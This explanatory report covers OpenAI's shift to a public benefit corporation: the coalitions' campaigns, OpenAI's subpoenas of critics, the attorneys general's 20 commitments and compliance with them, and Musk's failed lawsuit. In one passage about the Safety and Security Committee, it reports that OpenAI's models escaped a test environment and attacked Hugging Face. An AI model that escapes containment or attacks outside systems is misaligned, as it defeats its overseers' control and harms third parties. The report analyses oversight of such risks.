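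Those directors must also balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, whoever elected them. If they decided to release a very profitable model that the nonprofit's board considered too dangerous, the nonprofit might be able to dismiss them, but their replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to release the model too. Only significant shareholders could sue the PBC's directors for neglecting the public benefit. According to Not for Private Gain, there was no known reported case of any doing so since Delaware created PBCs more than a decade earlier.

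The coalition therefore asked the attorneys general to require the PBC's certificate to say that its directors and officers owed their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. To enforce that duty, the coalition wanted OpenAI either to give the nonprofit at least the powers it already had, including the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives, or to create an equally independent enforcement system.

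### OpenAI's case

OpenAI's lawyers set out its defence in their 15 May letter to Bonta. They were answering EyesOnOpenAI's petition, but their main argument applies just as well to Not for Private Gain.

The argument was that a nonprofit cannot steer AGI from a company that has fallen behind. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, and Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion. None of these companies had a charitable mission, and they could offer engineers and investors ordinary shares, while OpenAI could offer only an unfamiliar, capped interest. The lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join OpenAI's recent funding rounds for that reason, and that those who did invest had made a change of structure a condition. If OpenAI could not keep up, a few companies with no duty to the public might end up controlling AGI, and the nonprofit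 could do little about it even with full control of OpenAI.

This answer has merit, and it partly explains what had changed since Altman's testimony. OpenAI had long needed capital, but rivals were spending far more, and investors had started to set conditions.

The lawyers also argued that the nonprofit would give up very little. It alone would appoint the PBC's directors, and it could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. The nonprofit would also hold a large block of shares and have access to the PBC's technology and staff. OpenAI said the nonprofit had received fair value for the charitable assets it transferred to its subsidiary in 2019, based on an independent valuation. The lawyers pointed out that charities can own businesses, as the Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox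 browser. They dismissed the comparison with the 1990s because the nonprofit was not converting, and because the California statute behind those cases covers charities that run health facilities.

The lawyers were right about the statute, but the petitioners had also relied on general charitable trust law. Blue Cross had agreed to fund its foundations under pressure, so its case was more useful as an example of what regulators can obtain by bargaining than as a legal precedent. The lawyers' accusation that the petitioners had misdescribed the plan was less fair. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an investigation for the newsletter Obsolete, noted that the petition accurately described the plan OpenAI had at the time.

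The same investigation questioned the claim about reluctant investors, because Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, since some investors may refuse a deal that others compete to join. Those who invested also expected OpenAI to restructure, so their investment does not prove that the old structure could have kept attracting capital.

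Nonprofit control may not have been what put investors off, as Not for Private Gain had pointed out in April. The investor complaints that OpenAI cited in court were about profit caps and a complicated capital structure, and OpenAI had not explained why fixing those required the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI's revised plan supports the coalition's argument, since it removed the caps and gave everyone ordinary stock while leaving the nonprofit in charge.

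OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged that Delaware law would require the PBC's directors to balance the mission with shareholders' interests. They then said that the mission would stay the same, which does not explain what happens when the two conflict. The October agreement with California dealt with such conflicts only for safety and security.

### Why did OpenAI change course?

In its explanation, OpenAI credits "civic leaders" and the attorneys general. The campaigners can reasonably claim to be among those leaders, and OpenAI's lawyers used the phrase for the petitioners. But in April OpenAI had appointed a commission of prominent Californians, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, to advise it on charitable work, and Taylor may have had its members in mind. A company also has an obvious reason to say that it listened to the community rather than that officials left it no choice.

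OpenAI reversed its plan less than four weeks after the petition and less than three weeks after Not for Private Gain's letter, which suggests the campaigners may have influenced the decision. However, the idea of leaving some control with the nonprofit predated both. In its follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain cited a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off Musk's takeover bid.

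The attorneys general probably deserve more credit than the campaigners, because they could go to court to stop the restructuring and the campaigners could only ask them to. Jennings had been reviewing OpenAI for about six months before the April letters arrived. The petitioners wrote that Bonta had opened his investigation in response to concerns "previously raised by ourselves and others". Public Citizen's letters may have prompted it, but his office had asked OpenAI for information before EyesOnOpenAI's members sent their January letter.

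Musk's lawsuit added to the risk. In March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion because Musk had not shown he was likely to win (Fortune, 2025). But she offered to hold a trial as soon as that autumn, citing the public interest and the harm an unlawful conversion could do. Musk's $97.4 billion bid was also a problem, whether or not he meant it, because anyone who thought OpenAI was selling control too cheaply could cite the figure. Once OpenAI decided not to sell control, its lawyers could tell Bonta that the bid was irrelevant.

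Investors wanted OpenAI to restructure and had no obvious reason to press for nonprofit control, but their deadlines helped the people who did. According to Fortune, OpenAI had to finish by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. A long dispute with either state could have made it miss that date. Agreeing to keep the nonprofit in control also seems to have done little to put investors off. SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that, from SoftBank's perspective, "nothing has really changed". He had good reason to sound calm, but if he was right, the concession that satisfied the attorneys general made little difference to OpenAI's biggest new backer.

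Most plausibly, the attorneys general made the original plan too risky, and the funding deadline gave OpenAI a reason to settle quickly. The campaigners made it harder for either state to approve the plan quietly. They may have influenced the details more than the reversal itself. In early May, press reports suggested that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors. Not for Private Gain asked in its follow-up letter for the nonprofit to have that power, and OpenAI confirmed it to Bonta within days. The coalition also asked for a duty to put the mission first, and the October agreement included such a duty on safety and security matters. Government lawyers could have thought of both terms themselves, but the coalition had given them a detailed list.

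### The subpoenas

In the months between the reversal and the final agreement, OpenAI began sending subpoenas to its critics. The subpoenas were part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit and demanded documents from organisations that were not parties to it. At least seven nonprofits received them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), including leading members of both coalitions. The San Francisco Foundation had helped lead the petition, and staff of Encode and of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had signed both of Not for Private Gain's letters.

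The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, organised an open letter that asked OpenAI to be more transparent about its restructuring and gathered more than 10,000 signatures. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI later wanted to know who had funded the group, when, and how much they gave. It also wanted every document and communication about OpenAI's governance and structure. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the group's files included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees.

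A sheriff's deputy served OpenAI's subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, while he was at dinner. Encode had three full-time employees and had worked on SB 53, California's law on transparency for developers of advanced AI. OpenAI asked for Calvin's private communications about that bill. It also reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for documents about two other California bills, one of which might have barred OpenAI's conversion.

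OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk had funded the groups. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said he wanted to know whether Encode was working with parties that had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Kwon added that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. He later said the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. Ann O'Leary, one of the two lawyers who signed the May letter to Bonta, said OpenAI wanted to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

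A company fighting a lawsuit may fairly ask whether its opponent is paying someone who files a brief on his side, but OpenAI could have asked that in one question. Calvin and Johnston both said that Musk did not fund them, and the San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with him. Not for Private Gain had said in May that it had received no money from OpenAI's competitors. Private messages about a state bill would be unlikely to reveal donations from Musk, but they could show OpenAI how its critics lobby.

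In August a judge in the Musk case said the court was reconsidering an earlier decision to let OpenAI pursue some of this evidence, "having seen the scope of the discovery". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that requests like these would be expensive for small groups to answer or to fight. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, and it refused to hand over any documents. Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI had asked for. When he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down.

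The subpoenas also drew criticism from inside the company. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, thought the affair was a distraction from the restructuring.

The restructuring went through on 28 October with the nonprofit's assets still tied to OpenAI, so EyesOnOpenAI did not get the independent charity it wanted. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Bell said of the result in a report carried by KPBS (2025). As OpenAI later prepared to sell shares to the public, the Economic Security Project announced that the coalition had written to Bonta again, this time asking him to revisit his agreement with the company.

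## What did the attorneys general secure, and has OpenAI complied?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in return for 20 commitments, most of them about the nonprofit's power over the new public benefit corporation (PBC). A year later, OpenAI had kept most of the commitments that outsiders can check. The most important commitments are harder to judge because they concern how a few directors make decisions in private.

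OpenAI made largely the same commitments in both Delaware's Statement of No Objection and the memorandum of understanding that the California Department of Justice (2025) published. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), Rob Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritized safety and used charitable assets for their intended purpose.

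### Safety decisions

The PBC's directors must normally balance the mission against shareholders' interests, but paragraph 8 of the California memorandum requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. OpenAI had to put this rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, since Delaware law lets a certificate change how a board uses its authority. A shareholder who lost money because the board delayed a dangerous model would therefore find it very hard to complain that the directors had ignored the loss.

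The rule limits the reasons directors may act on, but it doesn't make them careful. The board might release a risky model because it believes a less responsible rival will otherwise take the lead. That reason concerns the mission, and it resembles the argument OpenAI's lawyers made for restructuring. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need emails or minutes showing that the directors were actually thinking about revenue.

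It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Paragraph 8 includes everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, but it has no general definition of a safety or security issue. Whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is obviously a safety issue, but how much computing power to give safety researchers could be a safety question or a budget question. The Not For Private Gain coalition welcomed the rule in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) but regretted that it did not explicitly cover other areas where profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

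Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safeguards for a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The nonprofit and the PBC must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI must tell Bonta before materially changing the committee's authority.

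The approval right has to be consistent with the committee's practice before the restructuring, and outsiders know little about that practice. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not released two years later. Bonta, unlike the public, can find out what the committee may block, because he is entitled to a copy of the contract.

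### Who chooses the PBC's directors?

In May, OpenAI's lawyers described to Bonta the power of the nonprofit (now called the OpenAI Foundation) to appoint the PBC's directors and veto major changes. Paragraphs 2 and 7 turn what they told him into commitments. The power to appoint directors comes with a special class of shares, called Class N, which only the nonprofit holds. The PBC may not issue more of these shares without the nonprofit's written approval. According to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett called it unusual for a minority shareholder to oversee a company in this way.

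The nonprofit can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's shareholders can too. They need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could use this vote against a director who seemed too keen on the mission. But the nonprofit would choose the replacement, and its own shares would make the vote difficult to win. If it holds 26% of the votes and opposes the dismissal, investors would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes.

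A bigger weakness is that the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The memorandum does not forbid giving them up, so an attorney general who wanted to stop it would have to rely on charity law, probably *Oberly v. Kirby*.

### Does the stop-and-assist commitment now bind OpenAI?

The restructuring replaced the company whose operating agreement had put the OpenAI Charter's principles ahead of profit. Paragraph 4 instead requires the PBC to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". In its own list of commitments, the Delaware Department of Justice put this a little more strongly, writing that the PBC will use those principles, without mentioning publication. According to Not For Private Gain, a lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions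 that we got".

This helps with standing, because an attorney general can now point to a signed agreement that mentions the Charter, whereas previously nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it. OpenAI's obligations under the agreement are less certain. On the narrowest reading, the PBC only has to keep the principles posted online. It seems more natural to read the agreement as requiring the PBC to follow them, because there is little point in making a company publish principles it can ignore. But a judge who accepted this broader reading would still have to decide which rival deserved OpenAI's help.

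Not For Private Gain considered the Charter an important concession, but concluded that the stop-and-assist commitment would have to be in the PBC's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally. The certificate does not include the commitment, which is probably most useful to an attorney general as supporting evidence in a wider case about the mission.

OpenAI might also rewrite the Charter. Paragraph 19 requires notice of certain amendments to the "PBC Delaware charter", but that phrase means the certificate of incorporation, and no similar rule covers the Charter's web page. Bonta could reply that OpenAI had promised to publish the text as it stood in October 2025. The question had not come up by September 2026, when the Charter was still online with its stop-and-assist commitment intact.

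### What the attorneys general can find out

Much of the memorandum is about keeping Bonta's office informed. Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress towards the mission. Under paragraph 18, members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet with the state twice a year, and senior people from the PBC must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also give the office "timely information about its operations" before these meetings.

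Paragraph 19 gives California 21 days' warning before the nonprofit consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- an amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The 21 days start only when OpenAI files a notice with all the required information. Bonta can hire experts to review the change, and the nonprofit has to pay their reasonable costs. That partly answers the old complaint that attorneys general lack the money for this work, although it covers only these transactions and not routine monitoring. He can't veto a change, but he has about three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or to ask a court to stop it.

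Not For Private Gain suggested that the attorneys general might end up supervising OpenAI more actively than before. Under the old structure, they could oversee the whole business through the nonprofit that managed it, but nothing required them to do so. The new agreements cover less of the business but provide for regular meetings.

### Going to court

Only Bonta, on behalf of the people of California, and OpenAI's nonprofit signed the California memorandum. Under paragraph 24, the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes between them, and both accepted its jurisdiction. If OpenAI broke a specific promise, Bonta could probably sue over the promise itself without first showing that California's charity law applies to a Delaware corporation.

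Campaigners, employees and ChatGPT users have no right to sue under the memorandum. They can send Bonta evidence and criticize him if he doesn't act on it.

The memorandum lists no penalties or remedies, so a judge would have to work out what to order. Ordering OpenAI to publish an overdue report might be simple, but ordering directors to think only about the mission would be much harder to supervise. The PBC is not a party, although many of the terms describe what it will do. Bonta would be suing the nonprofit, which is the PBC's controlling shareholder, and relying on it to use its powers over the company.

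Paragraph 27 requires both parties' written consent to terminate the memorandum, so OpenAI cannot end it alone. But OpenAI and a more sympathetic attorney general could agree to end it, and nothing in the memorandum requires them to consult the public first.

Bonta kept a way to challenge the deal itself. He relied on what OpenAI had told him when he agreed not to object, and paragraph 22 makes that agreement conditional on three things: OpenAI must not have left out any material fact, the terms must have been financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit, and there must have been no material change that would make OpenAI's information out of date. Paragraph 28 reserves all his rights. If he found that OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that his promise no longer held. It is less clear whether a change after the deal closed would have the same effect.

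Unwinding the restructuring would be hard even then, because investors have relied on it and California's Corporations Code restricts a court's power to cancel a charity's contracts. The threat of a challenge would probably be more useful for getting better terms than for restoring the old structure.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also has the right to advance notice of significant governance changes. She said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" to protect the public.

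### What the nonprofit gained and lost

The outcome was much better for the nonprofit than the December 2024 plan, but in several ways worse than the structure it replaced. The following comparison draws mainly on Not For Private Gain:

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
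| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints PBC directors and can halt releases |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Covered the business, through the nonprofit | Almost none over the business | Covers the nonprofit's use of its powers, and the 20 commitments |
| Independent majority on the board | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
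| Stop-and-assist commitment | Part of the company's principles | Not mentioned | PBC must publish the Charter |
| Caps on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned | None |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The 26% equity stake in the PBC made the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world. The nonprofit's power to choose directors comes separately, from its Class N shares. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had ceded almost three-quarters of nonprofit control to investors and employees, but that fraction is their share of the equity.

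The nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth about $500 billion, so the company would have to reach roughly $5 trillion to trigger the warrant if it issued no new shares. OpenAI described the extra equity as "significant" but did not disclose how many shares the nonprofit would get.

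Whether the nonprofit made a good trade depends on how well OpenAI does. If the company is merely very successful, 26% is worth far more than 2%. But the profit caps were meant for a more extreme case, in which AGI makes its owner extraordinarily rich. The other shareholders would now keep most of that wealth, unless the warrant is enormous. Not For Private Gain could not judge the exchange because OpenAI had not disclosed the warrant's full terms or the details of the caps.

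The coalition also worried that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when the public needed caution. The concern is fair, though the nonprofit's 26% stake already creates much the same incentive. The mission-only rule should help a little, because on safety questions directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests, including the nonprofit's.

The nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI altogether. Under the old structure, even Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, had no rights to AGI technology, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialize AGI. After the restructuring, Microsoft's rights extended to AGI. If OpenAI builds an AGI that is technically safe but likely to concentrate wealth or power in a few hands, the nonprofit can no longer directly decide how people may use it. It would have to treat the problem as a safety issue or replace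 the PBC's directors. Not For Private Gain called this a "poignant loss" but accepted that nonprofit governance of AGI would have been hard to combine with selling shares to the public.

In decisions that don't concern safety or security, the PBC's directors can now weigh shareholders' interests against the mission. These seem to include pricing, advertising and most product decisions. The old operating agreement put the mission first there too, at least on paper.

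### The Safety and Security Committee's first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI's compliance with each commitment. The coalition could confirm five. OpenAI had kept its headquarters in California, left the nonprofit's share rights and the mission unchanged, kept the Charter online, and allowed the committee to delay models. The coalition presumed compliance with eight others, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially broken, one as partly kept and one as uncertain, and two were not yet due. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether OpenAI is keeping nearly all these commitments or quietly breaking several.

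The best evidence about the committee comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He said there had been no pushback. Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know why it asked for the delays or how long they lasted. His testimony shows that the committee uses its power, but not whether it has ever blocked something that OpenAI's management badly wanted.

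The committee's record looks less reassuring after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The power to halt releases would not have helped, since the attack happened during testing, but the committee is also supposed to review safety practices during development. Not For Private Gain asked whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier failures to contain models, and what the committee had done about them. OpenAI said only that the committee would oversee the investigation into the attack.

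The coalition rated the mission-only rule as potentially broken because of such incidents, but the incidents alone are weak evidence. A company that puts speed ahead of safety would be likely to contain its models badly, but so would one whose staff misunderstood a new kind of risk, and Paragraph 8 does not forbid mistakes. To judge whether the rule was broken, Bonta would need to know what the directors discussed and whether the decisions reached them at all.

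The coalition's complaint about staff is stronger. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the trial that the nonprofit had no staff for safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The committee does not need to do its own research, but a few part-time directors can hardly check a large AI company's work if they depend on it to tell them what to check.

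OpenAI Report Card described proper staffing of the committee as a requirement of the memorandum, but the actual term, in paragraph 13, is less direct. It requires the PBC to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit's directors can get some. Unless they asked and the PBC refused, the shortage is probably their failure, and an attorney general would do better to question whether they met their duty of care to the charity.

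### Two boards, mostly the same people

The nonprofit's directors are supposed to supervise the PBC's directors, but in November 2025 every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, said in a story published by LAist that the committee needed more independence than this to work well.

Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board. It had not done so when Not For Private Gain compiled its September report. The two directors it appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards.

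OpenAI filled the gap on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano is a well-known researcher on the control of advanced AI who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop a standard method for training chatbots with human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

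On a very literal reading, Christiano's appointment may not satisfy the California memorandum. The memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit), which could mean that someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 had to stay off the PBC's. Delaware's version, as its Department of Justice summarized it, requires only that two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the PBC's board. OpenAI clearly meets that. Even OpenAI Report Card, which harshly criticizes the overlap, accepted that Christiano met the requirement.

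The difference still matters in practice because an existing director's departure from the PBC's board would have reduced the number of people with divided duties by one. Appointing a newcomer left that number unchanged, and nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards. The memorandum requires these directors to attend annual training from the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on their duties to each board. Training may help a conscientious director notice a conflict, but it will not give the nonprofit a majority of directors who are responsible only for the charity.

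Independence from OpenAI's business is a separate problem. Paragraph 15 requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning they are not managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's own board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the requirement is easy to meet if only employment counts. But Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers, and Not For Private Gain thought most of the directors had business ties that could affect their judgment.

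OpenAI Report Card pointed to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Such a contract does not necessarily break any commitment, since a company can manage a conflict by keeping those people out of the decision. Paragraph 16 requires OpenAI to have conflict-of-interest policies, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not published their details.

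### The annual report and OpenAI's own account

The PBC's first annual report should have answered some of these questions. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026, and the coalition expected it by late October, a year after the restructuring. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that date. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but sets no exact deadline, and the only content it requires is an account of progress towards the mission. A glossy report on scientific breakthroughs and charitable grants might well satisfy it.

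The coalition asked OpenAI to explain much more: what counts as a safety and security decision, when the committee had delayed models, how it learned of incidents, what staff it had, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The coalition also asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the stop-and-assist commitment and to describe any preparations to act on it. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing trade secrets.

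OpenAI's public statements about its nonprofit have focused on charity. In an update on the Foundation's work, OpenAI wrote that building powerful systems was only part of its mission, and that it also had to prepare for the new problems they would bring. The Foundation announced in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, including on life sciences and on making society more resilient to AI. $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's stake, which had grown to nearly $200 billion. OpenAI's main evidence that the nonprofit acts as a supervisor is Kolter's testimony that the committee had asked for delays and met no resistance.

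Critics have sometimes accused OpenAI of breaking commitments it did not make. For example, OpenAI Report Card highlighted the removal of "safely" from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax return, but paragraph 3 protects only the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on that point.

### The request to reopen the deal

In May 2026, while Musk's case was at trial, EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that had wanted OpenAI's charitable assets moved to an independent charity, sent Bonta a letter asking him to revisit his agreement. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) set out the letter's main concerns. The coalition thought evidence from the trial suggested that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they would gain personally, and that nobody had fully accounted for the nonprofit's assets. It also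 cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, which it thought raised questions about whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board.

The coalition asked Bonta to have an independent third party value the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and to make sure the nonprofit received what it was owed. It also asked him to examine whether the nonprofit's governance and its adherence to the memorandum gave enough protection against conflicts of interest.

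Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, a coalition member, said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. This is the coalition's most legally important accusation, because Bonta's agreement not to object depends on his having received all the material facts. Bonta would have to show that OpenAI knew something important and kept it from him. Evidence that executives had thought about their own wealth would not be enough. The request for a valuation is harder to justify on its own, since Delaware had already hired a financial adviser to analyse the deal, but it would be much stronger if the adviser had worked from incomplete information.

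Bonta put more pressure on OpenAI that autumn, using other legal powers. In September he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He also served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of his investigation into incidents involving its models (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). In November he sued the Foundation and the PBC under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

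That lawsuit still has some bearing on the memorandum. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta's lawyers accused OpenAI of refusing to give his office detailed information about its safety incidents. No court has ruled on the accusation, and answering a subpoena is different from preparing for a quarterly meeting. But if the accusation is true, the regular meetings had not given the state the understanding of OpenAI that they were supposed to provide. In this case against the Foundation, the lawyers also quoted one of its own directors, Christiano, on the danger of losing control of AI, attributing his warning to "current and former employees".

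### What would happen after a share offering?

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share offering, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In September it ruled out an offering before 2027, and Altman spoke of safety risks, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

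Nothing in the memorandum ends the nonprofit's powers when the PBC goes public. The nonprofit would keep its Class N shares and would have to approve most new kinds of shares with a vote for directors. An ordinary offering might not require the 21 days' notice to California if it did not change who controlled the PBC or weaken the Class N shares. The Safety and Security Committee's approval right depends on a separate contract that the public has not seen. Not For Private Gain therefore asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers and the committee's rights would survive.

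An offering could weaken the nonprofit without changing either. If the PBC issued enough new shares to reduce the nonprofit's stake from 26% to 20%, investors would need about 83% of the other votes, instead of 90%, to dismiss a director over the nonprofit's objection. Public shareholders might also press the nonprofit to give up its Class N shares, perhaps in exchange for more ordinary stock. The nonprofit's board could agree after giving the state notice. Unless its membership changes, nine of the 11 people voting would also be directors of the PBC.

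## Why did Musk's lawsuit fail, and what did it leave undecided?

Elon Musk lost because he sued too late. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, found that he had missed the deadlines for his claims over OpenAI's turn towards profit, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity.

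### From 26 claims to three

Musk first sued in February 2024 and withdrew that case in June. On 5 August he filed a new complaint in federal court, and that case eventually reached trial. On 14 November he added Microsoft as a defendant, and his own company xAI and the former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis as plaintiffs. By then he was making 26 claims, many of which had little to do with charity.

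Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the case over the next year and a half. She set the antitrust claims aside for a possible later phase. In August 2025 she dismissed Musk's racketeering claims and let OpenAI countersue him over alleged harassment and his $97.4 billion bid, which OpenAI called a sham (Daily Journal, *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment*, 2025). In January 2026 she refused OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial. But she rejected the claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, because Musk had no contract with Microsoft or anything close to one (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). Two fraud claims survived that ruling but were not on the jury's verdict form.

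The central claim left for the jury was breach of charitable trust, against Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk had to prove that his donations had created a trust for a specific purpose and that the defendants had breached it. A gift for a charity's general purposes would not count. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026), the judge gave the example of a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease, as opposed to a gift to the hospital generally. Musk said he had given $38 million specifically for safe, open-source AI that would not make anyone rich, while OpenAI said the money was for general support.

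Musk also claimed unjust enrichment against the same defendants and OpenAI's new PBC. That claim required him to show that they had profited improperly from his contributions. Brockman disclosed at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust. He had to prove that OpenAI's leaders had committed the breach and that Microsoft had knowingly helped them, but he did not have to separate out the harm Microsoft itself caused. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers explained that someone who helps with a wrong can be liable for what the main wrongdoer did.

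### Can emails create a charitable trust?

Musk had no gift agreement, so he relied mainly on emails between OpenAI's founders to show that his money came with conditions. Their first real test came when he asked the judge for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion until the trial. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that he will probably win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an injunction.

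Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) goes through the emails one by one. In June 2015 Altman outlined a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk answered, "Agree on all." In September 2017 Musk complained that he might be "a fool" paying for someone else's startup, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

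The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence its founders had sought Musk's money on these terms. But OpenAI had evidence suggesting that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. The judge called his chances of proving a trust a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

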